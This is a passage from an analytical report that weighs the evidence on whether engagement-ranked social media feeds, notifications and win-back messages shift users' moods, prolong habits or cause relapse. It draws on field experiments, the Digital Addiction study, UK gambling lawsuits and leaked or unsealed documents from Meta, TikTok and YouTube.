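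The design rules out homophily (gloomy people choosing gloomy friends) because people's moods don't affect whether it rains where their friends live. The result is more convincing because the next day's rain had no effect on what friends wrote, and the estimates hardly changed when the team accounted for posts about the weather. The design can't show that the emotion spread through Facebook, since friends may also have phoned each other. Like the 2012 experiment, it is limited by measuring words instead of feelings.

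*Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) used observational data without a natural experiment. For 3,800 random Twitter users, Ferrara and Yang reconstructed what the accounts each user followed had posted in the hour before each of the user's tweets. Before a negative tweet, 21.6% of those posts were negative, compared with 17.3% in a baseline made by shuffling everyone's posts together. Before a positive tweet, 38.9% were positive, compared with 34.4% in the baseline.

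Because the baseline mixed all users together, a pessimist who follows other pessimists would produce this pattern without being affected by their moods. Ferrara and Yang acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. Shuffling each user's own hours would have controlled for lasting differences between people, but not for shared events such as a lost football match. Ferrara and Yang also treat the roughly 20% of users who matched the prevailing emotion in more than half of their tweets as highly susceptible. Some of these users may have had few tweets in the sample and matched by chance.

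Both studies suggest that cheerfulness spreads at least as easily as gloom, but neither tested a ranking algorithm. Twitter did not introduce one until 2016 (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*), so Ferrara and Yang studied reactions to a feed that no algorithm had ranked.

### Asking people how they feel

Better evidence comes from asking users directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

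Tweets chosen by the algorithm made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, more anxious by 0.12 and sadder by 0.09, but also happier by 0.12. For political tweets alone, the increase in anger was 0.37. The algorithm seems to have selected for tweets that provoke strong emotions in general, especially anger.

Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad. They reasoned that platforms choose algorithms by testing whether people come back, and that good moods bring people back. Only the prediction about happiness held. Readers didn't want the anger, either. They rated the algorithm's political tweets as less worth seeing than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. When the researchers re-sorted the same tweets by what each person said they wanted to see, the new list made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious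 than the algorithm's list did.

These are survey respondents' reactions to single tweets. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied conditions closer to ordinary use. (Science published the experiment a year later as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.) A browser extension rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. After three days without changes, it moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms for a week. One experiment pushed these posts far down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91%. The other added about 11 a day and raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

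Short surveys in the feed asked people how they felt on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Anger | Sadness | Calm and excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −5.1 points | −3.7 points | No significant change |
| More hostile posts | +5.1 points | +4.4 points | No significant change |

This is the clearest evidence that the order of a feed can change how people feel. Most participants did not notice that the extension had done anything, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

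Where the surveys appeared helps explain why removing 85 posts a day and adding 11 had such similar effects. In both experiments, the questions came just after the spot where a hostile post either appeared or was missing, so the 5 points probably measure the effect of one recent post rather than the mood of a whole day. When the researchers asked again the day after the experiment, the differences were too small to be significant. But this time people rated how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week, on a scale with only five steps, which could have missed a modest lasting effect. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were likely short-lived.

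### Weeks and months

If engagement ranking wears people down slowly, longer experiments should show it. Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 X users in 2023 to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady's team built three feeds for 2,000 users of Bluesky, which lets outsiders supply the ranking. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers meant to be better for society than the platforms' own. Some promoted compassionate or even-handed posts, one also demoted toxic posts, and one added reliable news.

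| Experiment | Length | How people felt | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, chronological users switched to the algorithm (1,206 people) | 7 weeks | Low wellbeing +0.03 standard deviations, not significant | Engagement +0.14 standard deviations |
| X, algorithm users switched to chronological (3,759 people) | 7 weeks | Low wellbeing +0.01, not significant | Engagement −0.06, not significant |
| Bluesky, engagement ranking against two other feeds (2,000 people) | 8 weeks | After the 2024 election, enjoyed the platform less than people whose feed limited extreme users | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |
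| Facebook, Reddit and X, new rankers against the usual ones (9,386 people) | Up to 6 months | No detectable effect on wellbeing; slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.04) | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |

In the first row, X's algorithm raised engagement without measurably reducing wellbeing. We calculate from the published estimate and its P value that a harm of more than about 0.1 standard deviations is unlikely. One possible reason is that the algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, but also many more from entertainment accounts. This mix fits Milli and colleagues' finding that the algorithm raised both anger and happiness.

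Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction, which reflects how people judge their lives rather than how they feel in the moment. Stray and colleagues asked questions closer to mood, such as how often people had felt cheerful, calm or rested, and still found no effect. Their study could detect a change of 0.04 standard deviations in people's experiences on the platforms, so it would probably have detected a wellbeing effect several times that size. However, it altered feeds only in desktop browsers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones, and fewer than half of the participants answered the last survey.

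On Bluesky, the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. The release describes users' enjoyment of the platform but not their mood, so it is harder to tell whether this difference in content affected their mood.

People also reported slightly worse experiences with the friendlier rankers, which was unexpected. This occurred mainly with the ranker that added news and one that showed politicians and voters defying stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that the news may have been upsetting, or that these rankers displaced posts that people valued. Designers who remove anger from a feed therefore have to ask users whether they feel better, rather than assume it.

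These studies tested ordinary engagement ranking and some milder alternatives. None tried to make people miserable for months, which no ethics board would allow. The results don't show what a system could do if its training rewarded low moods, or whether a small group of users suffers while the average stays flat.

### Whether a bad mood leads to more use

A platform gains nothing from upsetting its users unless they use it more when upset. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment offers indirect evidence on this, because it randomly assigned some people to see more hostile posts, which made them angrier and sadder. They opened X 1.53 times a day, compared with 1.65 in the control group, but neither this difference nor the one in time spent was significant. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the friendlier rankers increased time spent on X, the opposite of what we would expect if hostility kept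 people on the platform, but reduced it on Facebook and Reddit.

These results weaken the case for mood-shifting but don't close it. An experiment on 1,256 people could never detect an effect as small as Pinterest's 0.1% gain in time spent. There is also evidence on the other side. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment as causal evidence that toxic posts draw more engagement. (ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) defines these as rude, disrespectful or hostile.)

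The most specific account of how anger becomes engagement is about X. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports on a 2026 study of 715 users, in which the algorithm tended to promote posts that clashed with people's stated values. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, explained that X gives a reply far more weight than a like, although replies make up less than 7% of interactions. People reply to posts that infuriate them, and the algorithm then shows them more posts like those. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the company had known angry replies were having this effect. He said X had since given replies to friends' posts 15 times the weight, and that this had greatly reduced the problem.

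People can learn a pattern in which anger produces engagement and engagement produces more anger. But anger makes people act, and a sad or lonely person may behave quite differently. The pattern also doesn't require a lasting change in mood. Someone can write an angry reply in a minute, and may come back that evening in a good mood because people answered it.

A feeling can itself bring people back only if it lasts until their next visit. Piccardi and colleagues' participants opened X about one and a half times a day, so their visits were about 15 hours apart. If anger halved every three hours, which is slow, a rise of 5 points would shrink to less than 0.2 by the next visit. The measured effects are therefore more likely to lengthen the current session than to cause another one, unless each visit adds to a mood that hasn't yet faded.

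Studies that follow the same people through the day can show more about timing. Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht (2024), in *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being*, surveyed 252 American Twitter users five times a day for a week. Using Twitter predicted lower wellbeing, more outrage and a stronger sense of belonging over the next 30 minutes. Most of these associations came from changes within each person, so they weren't just a result of unhappy people using Twitter more. Scrolling without taking part was associated with lower wellbeing, and social use with a stronger sense of belonging.

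This result supports the idea that use lowers mood, but some of it could arise because low mood leads to use. For example, someone who feels bored and low at 3:00 might open Twitter and still feel that way at 3:30. Asking people how they feel before each session would show which came first. Researchers should also record what each person chooses to read, because low mood might lead people to pick gloomier posts without changing how long they stay.

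Such a study need not be enormous. The result in the two-mood example depended on whether low-mood sessions lasted more than about 13.1 minutes, compared with 12 in a good mood. If the standard deviation of session length is about equal to the mean, detecting that 9% difference would take roughly 1,900 sessions in each mood. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues collected 6,218 responses, so a study of similar size that also logged sessions could detect the difference if people felt low about a third of the time.

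## Checking whether a system prolongs habits and brings people back after they quit

Someone may open the same app every morning for years, or return to it a month after deleting it, because of habit, weak self-control, or simply because they like it. A mood that fades in a few hours cannot explain this behavior. Usage logs look much the same in all three cases, although an engagement optimizer has little to exploit if the person simply likes the app.

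### Habit, self-control and enjoyment

Economists say people have a habit when past use of an app makes them want to use it more in the future. People have a self-control problem when they use the app more than they would have chosen in advance. Either can exist without the other. For example, someone may read the news at breakfast out of habit and be content with that, while someone else may scroll past their chosen bedtime every night, even if yesterday's scrolling has no effect on today's.

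Researchers can separate these explanations by paying some people to use an app less for a few weeks, then stopping the payments. They can also offer people limits they are free to ignore, and ask them beforehand how much they expect to use the app.

| If the cause is only... | Use after the payments end | Demand for limits | Use compared with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Returns at once to the level of the unpaid group | Low | About the same |
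| Habit | Stays lower for a while | Low | About the same, if people foresee the habit |
| A self-control problem | Returns at once | High, if people know they have the problem | Higher, if they underestimate it |

Lower use after the payments end doesn't prove that people had a habit in the everyday sense. They may have learned during three weeks away that they don't miss the app, or their friends may have got used to reaching them in other ways.

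### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song combined these tests in one experiment. Between March and July 2020, they recorded how long 1,933 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. The average was 153 minutes a day. A random quarter learned that they would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from this use during a three-week period starting three weeks later. Separately, a random 60% got an optional tool for setting daily limits on their apps. Most could override a limit, some only after waiting up to 20 minutes.

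While the payments lasted, people in the paid group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a drop of 39%. The difference was still 19 minutes in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. If people used the apps only because they enjoyed them, the difference would have disappeared as soon as the payments ended. People also can't have enjoyed all of their scrolling very much, since they gave up more than a third of it for $2.50 an hour.

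The three-week wait before the payments began tested whether people plan ahead, as the theory of rational addiction predicts. Planners should have cut down during the wait, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. Participants did use the apps about 5 minutes a day less, but mostly in the first half of the wait, when planners would have had less reason to cut down. The response in the second half was only 12% of what full foresight would produce. Yet participants correctly predicted that the payments would keep reducing their use after the payments ended, so they seem to have known about the habit without acting on that knowledge.

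The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. In the last three weeks, 78% of the people who had the tool still had limits low enough to restrict their normal use. On average they would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, although 42% would have given up nothing. They spent about half of the time they saved on other apps on the same phone. People with neither the payments nor the tool used the apps for about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted.

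Other economists have argued that people may accept such tools to please the researchers, or because they haven't thought the choice through. Allcott and colleagues reply that this might explain why someone signs an unfamiliar contract once, but not why most people kept their limits for 12 weeks. This is a good argument that people wanted limits, but a weaker one about how much they wanted them, because the surveys had walked participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal. Only 5% of the people who first signed up for the study already used an app to restrict their phone use.

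### Where the 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of this use, or 48 minutes a day. The experiment measured only about half of that directly. The rest comes from a model with a habit stock. The share of the stock that survives from one three-week period to the next follows from how fast the effect of the payments faded:

carry-over = 12/19 − 19/56 ≈ 0.29

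With unrounded data it is 0.30. On these estimates, an extra minute a day in one period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after that, and about 0.49 in total. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, which the model treats as the direct effect of removing temptation. If D is the full long-run effect, then

D = 24.3 + 0.49D

so D is about 48 minutes.

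The effect of the limits showed no sign of this multiplier. If using an app less weakens the habit, the effect should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Without the multiplier, self-control problems would account for about 16% of use.

Some other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The model assumes that the limits removed all temptation, although people often overrode them, and it ignores that one person's use may draw in their friends. It also assumes that use changes linearly with price, which could bias the estimate either way. Most of the alternative versions the researchers tried gave larger effects.

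Individuals also differ widely from the average. In *Digital addiction*, a summary for policymakers, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also note that the experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short video spread across most platforms. The average participant was 34, so the estimate may not hold for teenagers.

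None of these figures isolates the recommender's effect. Everyone in the experiment had the platforms' usual feeds, and browsers accounted for 44 of the 153 minutes. The habit may come partly from ranking and partly from wanting to know what friends are doing. To separate the two, researchers would have to change the ranking temporarily and measure how long the effect on use lasts after they change it back.

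The seven-week X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to this kind of check. Engagement rose when people switched to the algorithmic feed, but did not fall significantly when others switched away from it. Habits formed under the algorithm could explain that difference. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may have been different kinds of people.

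### What happens after people stop

In deactivation trials, people stop using a platform entirely for a few weeks. The table compares two of these trials with the two treatments in *Digital Addiction*. One trial was published in 2020, and the other covered Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. The figures come from Allcott and colleagues and the original paper.

| Trial | Reduction in use | Length | Change in wellbeing index |
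|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook (2020 paper) | 60 minutes a day | 4 weeks | +0.09 standard deviations |
| Leaving Facebook or Instagram (2025 paper) | One platform | 5 additional weeks | About +0.05 |
| Payments to cut down | 56 minutes a day | 3 weeks | +0.09 |
| Optional limits | 22 minutes a day | Up to 6 weeks | +0.04, not significant |

These gains are small. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people, ranked by wellbeing, up three or four places. Leaving Facebook improved wellbeing no more than cutting about the same amount of time from several apps, which suggests that people don't have to quit completely to benefit. This comparison is rough because the studies took place in different years and covered different apps.

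The result for payments is also less certain than it looks, because correcting for tests of several outcomes raises its P value from 0.026 to 0.09. Most of the improvement was in concentration and distraction. Neither payments nor limits had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those paid to use their phones less may have been inclined to report that it helped them.

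A single number cannot show whether people felt worse before they felt better. Suppose that quitting lowers someone's mood by 0.2 standard deviations in the first week and raises it by 0.1 in each of the next three. A survey about the last week would show a gain of 0.1, but the average gain over the four weeks would be only 0.025. The 2025 trial measured the effect of five additional weeks away, so any early dip that both groups went through would cancel out. *Digital Addiction* measured wellbeing with questions about the past three weeks as a whole. The researchers also texted participants questions three times a week, but used the answers to measure addiction rather than mood.

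If people's wellbeing dips in the first days after they quit, that may be when a message from the platform is most likely to bring them back, because they have not yet felt any benefit from leaving.

Dropout can hide the same problem, because the people who find it hardest to stay away are probably the most likely to leave a trial. *Digital Addiction* lost only 5.6% of its participants after the treatments began. The researchers gave two surveys before the treatments so that unreliable people would leave early, and they paid participants most of the fee at the end.

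The payments also provide the best evidence on how quickly use returns. About two-thirds of the reduction had disappeared in the first three weeks after the payments ended, and nearly 80% had disappeared in the three weeks after that. The platforms were presumably sending notifications throughout. Since Facebook's notification system takes inactivity into account, people who cut down may have received different notifications from everyone else. The researchers recorded which app was open but not what it showed or sent, so nobody can tell how much of the return was due to habit and how much to the platforms' efforts to bring people back.

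Habit in this model also fades too quickly to explain a relapse months later. With a carry-over of 0.30, less than 1% of the habit stock is left after 12 weeks without use. Someone who comes back then must be responding to something else, such as boredom, a friend's invitation or a notification. But the habit would soon rebuild. We calculate from the published estimates that an average user who started again with no habit stock would spend 78 minutes a day on the apps in the first three weeks, 105 in the next three and 133 in the fourth three-week period, on the way back to 153. A message that causes a single return could therefore lead to much more use than the first visit alone.

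### Four ways a system could cause a relapse

People who are trying to quit are more likely to relapse at some times than at others. In *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*, Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026) explain that cravings, reminders of the habit and self-control all fluctuate. They review systems that use phone data to predict when someone is at risk and offer support at that moment. An engagement optimizer could use a similar prediction to invite the person back instead. This is plausible, but a review of treatments is not evidence that platforms do it.

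Companies send win-back messages to people who have stopped using a product, sometimes offering a discount or listing what the person has missed. A company can easily overstate the effect of these messages by counting everyone who returns after getting one. For example, if 4% of 100,000 former users return after a message, but 3.4% would have returned without it, the message caused only 600 of the 4,000 returns. The company can measure this difference by withholding the message from a random group and comparing return rates.

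One version of LinkedIn's system sets a lower threshold for notifying people who seldom come back on their own, which is direct evidence of part of the mechanism for notifications sent after an absence. If someone who has quit opens the app once on a bad evening, such a system may also classify them as an active user again and send more notifications just when they are trying to stop for a second time. This can happen without anyone designing it, but the published tests don't show how often it does.

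A streak is the number of consecutive days a person has used an app. Missing a day resets the count, which gives people a reason to open the app on days when they otherwise wouldn't. This could prolong a habit, but it could make relapse either more or less likely. Once a person has quit and lost the streak, they no longer have that reason to return unless the company offers to restore the streak. The argument that streaks cause relapse therefore rests on a proposed mechanism, and a fairly weak one. A company could test it by offering to restore broken streaks for a random half of the people who lose them.

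A feed could also revive old interests. Someone who left a video app to get away from diet content may be shown it again on their first day back, because their old viewing history is still the recommender's best predictor of what they will watch. This too is only a possible mechanism. To test it, a platform could give a random half of returning users an empty history, then compare the two groups on how much they watch and whether they are glad to be back. Users with an empty history may watch less simply because their recommendations are worse, so the second measure is essential.

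### What the gambling cases show

Betting companies record every stake, and former customers and their families have sued several of them. Readers can learn more about how companies contact heavy users from these lawsuits than from what social media platforms usually disclose.

The most detailed case is a claim against Sky Betting and Gaming by a man the courts call RTM. He was a problem gambler who had recovered by early 2019. He complained about marketing from the two years before that, so the case is about whether the company prolonged his habit, not whether it caused a relapse.

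According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), RTM activated his account in April 2017 and at first received no direct marketing. On 26 July the company recorded a change in his preferences, and two days later it began marketing to him. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports his claim that the emails came twice a day on average. The company built profiles of its customers, mainly from their transactions. Its records show that when it asked customers to renew their consent in April 2018, RTM ticked the boxes and kept his existing marketing preferences, though he said he didn't remember doing so.

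In January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favor. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. She thought he may even have craved the marketing. She concluded that he had not given legally valid consent, so the company's marketing and use of his data were unlawful.

The Court of Appeal overturned this decision in April 2026. It held that consent depends on what a person communicates and on the circumstances in which the company asks for it, such as whether the information is clear. Neither the person's state of mind nor the company's knowledge of it matters. Otherwise, the court reasoned, no company could be sure of complying with the law, and sellers of alcohol and many other businesses would face the same uncertainty.

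RTM's case isn't over, because his claims that the company used his data unfairly must go back to the High Court. The Court of Appeal also suggested an argument he hadn't made, that a company might be treating someone unfairly if it uses their data when it knows, or should know, that something has compromised their ability to choose. Such a rule would create difficulties for a platform that can predict relapse, since the prediction itself could count as knowledge.

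The Court of Appeal did not decide whether the marketing made RTM gamble more, as he alleges. Comparing his bets before and after 28 July 2017 wouldn't settle the question either. The court thought he had most likely ticked a box to receive marketing, and people may do that when their interest in gambling is already rising, so his losses could have grown without any emails. To measure the effect of the emails, a company would have to stop sending them to a random group of customers who had agreed to receive them.

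Negligence claims face a different obstacle, because a court may find that the company owed the gambler no duty of care. Claims Journal's *UK’s Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers* (2026) reports that the family of Luke Ashton, who died by suicide in 2021, alleged that Betfair had encouraged him to bet and worsened his gambling disorder. Betfair denied this. *High Court Dismisses Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (2026) reports that the High Court ruled in November 2026 that the company had owed him no duty of care.

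Evans (2026), in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*, quotes a lawyer who thinks the ruling matters mainly because it narrows when a company can be held to have known about a customer's disorder. The lawyer is a partner at Wiggin, which represented Sky Betting and Gaming against RTM. An earlier claim against Betfair, by a Mr Gibson, failed for a similar reason. The law firm CMS explains that his appeal failed because of the finding that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known about his gambling problem.

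These defeats are poor evidence that betting companies don't prolong habits, because a court can reject a claim without deciding what effect the marketing had. They may also give companies a reason not to find out which customers are in trouble. If liability depends on knowledge, a company that studies relapse takes on a legal risk that a competitor can avoid by not studying it.

### Testing whether contact causes relapse

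Many companies already withhold messages from random users to measure how the messages affect visits. To learn about relapse, they would also need to know whether each person meant to stay away and how that person felt afterwards.

A platform could begin by asking a large sample of users how much they want to use it over the next three months. This is worth asking because in *Digital Addiction*, payments and limits improved a combined index of addiction and wellbeing two to three times as much for people who had shown above-average interest in restricting their phone use as for other participants. When some of the sample later quit or cut down, the platform would randomly assign them to receive either its usual messages or none, and record their use on every device for several months. It would also send all of them short questions about their mood through a channel that doesn't require opening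 the app.

The messages are causing relapse if they bring back people who had said they wanted to stop, and those people keep using the platform. If they bring back only people who had drifted away without meaning to, the messages are working as reminders. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase from 3.4% to 4% in the earlier example, at the usual 5% significance level, the platform would need about 15,500 people in each group who had wanted to stop. If a tenth of former users had wanted to stop, that would require about 155,000 former users per group, which a large platform could easily find.

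The effect on wellbeing is much harder to detect, because the messages change the behavior of so few people. Suppose returning lowers a person's wellbeing by half a standard deviation, which would be a serious harm. If the messages cause only 0.6% of the group to return, the group's average falls by 0.003 standard deviations. Detecting that would take mood surveys from about 1.7 million people in each group.

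It would be more practical to measure the two links separately. The message trial would show how many people relapse because of the messages. A second trial could recruit people who want to quit, pay a random half of them to stay away, as the deactivation trials do, and compare their wellbeing with that of the unpaid half. Multiplying the two results would give a rough estimate of the total harm. The estimate could be wrong if people who respond to a message differ from those who respond to money. Those who respond to a message may be lonelier, for instance, and either suffer more from returning or benefit more from the company.

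## Reading leaked and unsealed company documents

Outsiders can rarely run trials like these, so they often depend on documents written by a platform's staff. Some of those documents leaked, and courts have unsealed many more since 2025. A sentence that sounds like a confession may be a joke, so a reader should ask four questions before relying on it.

1. Who wrote it, and for whom? A researcher reporting to colleagues has less reason to exaggerate than someone selling ads, such as the executives behind the 2017 pitch to an Australian bank. The writer must also have been in a position to know. An engineer knows what a ranking model rewards, but may have no idea what it does to teenagers.
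2. Is it an experiment, a survey or an opinion? Only an experiment compares people with what would have happened otherwise. A survey can count the people who blame an app for how they feel.
3. Did a decision follow? A feature that staff proposed and nobody built is evidence of a temptation. If the company launched it despite a warning, the warning is evidence of what the company knew.
4. What is on the surrounding pages? A sample size, a definition or the next message in a chat can change what a quotation means.

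### The Instagram surveys

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on documents that Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, had copied before leaving the company. The best-known line came from a 2019 slide by Instagram researchers: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

The exact figure was 32% of the teenage girls who reported body image issues, not of all teenage girls. The researchers asked users about 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, and those who had recently had a problem judged whether Instagram made it better, worse or no different. If 400 out of 1,000 girls had body image issues (an invented number), 128 would say Instagram made them worse, or about 13% of all the girls.

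Another widely quoted result, from a survey of about 2,500 teenagers, was that 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts and 6% of American ones traced those thoughts to Instagram. According to Facebook, these teenagers made up about 1% of everyone surveyed.

Facebook published a rebuttal and annotated copies of two slide decks that month. The company pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Even on body image, about two-thirds reported that it helped or made no difference. Facebook also argued, correctly, that the surveys could not show cause and effect. But that limit applies to the favorable answers as much as the unfavorable ones, because a girl who credits Instagram with easing her loneliness can't know how lonely she would have been without it. Facebook's own researchers had also chosen the causal wording,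 in a deck they wrote for colleagues.

The leak also covered an experiment in which Instagram hid the number of likes on posts. Staff told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that overall measures of wellbeing had not changed. The company later let everyone hide the counts, after executives argued that it would look good to the press and parents. This null result is stronger evidence about cause than the 32%, although it concerns only one feature.

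### Project Mercury

Meta also ran an experiment, Project Mercury, on leaving its platforms. It began in 2019 as a study of polarization, news habits, wellbeing and daily social life, according to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*. In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to a brief by American school districts described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). According to an earlier version of the story in The Jakarta Post (2025), participants left Instagram too.

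Meta then called off further work. According to the brief, the company decided internally that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the findings, but at least one researcher privately insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta has said publicly that the method was flawed. Legal Reader gives a fuller version of Meta's explanation, in which Mercury was a pilot meant to overcome the effect of people's expectations and failed to do so.

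Meta's objection is reasonable, because participants know they have left Facebook, and someone who has read that social media causes depression may feel better after a week away simply because she expects to. But the same problem affects the published deactivation trials, including the 2020 election study that Meta employees co-wrote. Meta could have tested its objection by asking participants beforehand what they expected and checking whether only the optimists improved, but it stopped the research without doing so.

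The news reports give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, so Mercury adds little to the published trials beyond another result in the same direction. But if people already felt better after a week, a large dip in the first days after quitting is less likely, unless those who struggled most had dropped out.

The school districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew. That would matter a great deal to a court, but it wouldn't make the study any stronger.

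### Béjar's survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021 and worked on a survey that asked some 238,000 users about the previous seven days. Among users under 16, 13% reported receiving unwanted sexual advances, and more than a fifth reported feeling worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts. Béjar emailed results to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021. Two years later he told a Senate subcommittee that the company had not acted on them.

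The survey was large and asked about a short, recent period. People can report whether they received an unwanted advance more reliably than they can explain why they felt worse. Meta replied that such surveys measure something different from its usual metric, prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules.

Both measures can be accurate. Suppose one view in 1,000 is of a post that breaks the rules, and a girl sees 1,500 posts a week. If the rule-breaking posts are spread evenly, she has a 78% chance of seeing at least one. A platform can therefore report a prevalence of 0.1% while most of its users have a bad experience every week.

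### TikTok's 260 videos

In October 2024, reporters read passages that Kentucky had tried to black out in its lawsuit against TikTok. According to the complaint, TikTok had worked out that it takes 260 videos to form a habit. The state's investigators added that a video can last just 8 seconds, so a person could become addicted in under 35 minutes.

Only the figure of 260 videos comes from TikTok. The investigators converted it to a viewing time using the length of a very short clip, but at 30 seconds each, 260 videos take over two hours to watch. They also treated a habit as an addiction. The passages don't show how TikTok arrived at the number. If analysts only found that people who watch 260 videos tend to keep coming back, part of the reason may be that people who like TikTok watch more of it.

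The complaint's evidence on time limits is stronger, because TikTok had tested them. A prompt appeared after 60 minutes, and teenagers could choose to carry on. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent. TikTok responded that the state had quoted selectively from outdated documents.

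In *Digital Addiction*, people set their own time limits, and some had to wait before they could override them. These limits cut use by 16%. TikTok's result is therefore a reason to doubt prompts that are easy to dismiss, rather than time limits in general.

### What the 2026 trials disclosed

The most famous exchange from the court files is a chat between Meta employees on September 10, 2020. In The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026), one alarmed researcher writes that Instagram "is a drug", that "we're basically pushers", and that people binge on it until they can't feel reward. Katzenberger's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2025) attributes "is a drug" to a senior researcher and "we're basically pushers" to a colleague, whose reply began with "LOL". The researcher later testified that the comments were sarcastic. Testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) joins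 the two remarks with an ellipsis into a single quotation from "a Meta employee".

The researcher had a reason to play the chat down years later, but the original message did include "LOL", so the researcher may have been joking. Sincere or not, the remark about reward is an opinion without data. The same researcher also wrote that directives from above push everything towards making people come back. This second remark deserves more weight because it describes the researcher's own workplace.

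The states' case against Meta opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Scottish Legal News' *Meta accused of hiding evidence that Instagram is addictive to teenagers* reports that a lawyer for California quoted the line "Teens are hooked despite how it makes them feel" from internal documents. The states also planned to use a 2019 survey of 2,500 teenagers. This appears to be the source of the suicidal-thought figures that leaked in 2021, so it is probably not a separate finding.

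Jurors also heard that young users "are the best ones", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). The phrase matches the title of a 2018 report in an exhibit list published by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, in *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech’s “Top Priority”* (2026). In that report, young users were "best" because they kept using the product longer. This is an unattractive way to talk about children, but the finding is about retention, and people also stay with products they like.

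"Creatures of Habit," a 2019 Instagram study, is more troubling. It concluded that teenagers "can't switch off from Instagram even if they want to" and talk about it the way addicts do. The study relied on what teenagers said about their own use, which is the right source for whether they wanted to stop, but not for what kept them using Instagram.

YouTube's documents are most informative about what the company had not measured. In 2018, staff suspected that autoplay was disrupting sleep and suggested limiting it at night. On 2021 slides about autoplay and wellbeing, someone asked how the company was measuring wellbeing, and the answer was "we're not?" In an undated draft, staff admitted they didn't know whether reminders to take a break or go to bed worked.

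In a 2021 strategy document, TikTok staff wrote that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant". They were arguing for better wellbeing tools, so they had a reason to stress the problem. They also cited research finding that the main deterrent to using TikTok was the belief that it is addictive, which gave the company a commercial reason to offer such tools.

Context matters most for another TikTok quotation. An expert for the plaintiffs cited a document containing the line "We give spinach to kids in China and opium to kids in America." TikTok told Katzenberger that the document only recorded a false claim made by other people. That is plausible because a well-known critic of the industry had made the same comparison on American television in 2022, but outsiders would need the full page to check.

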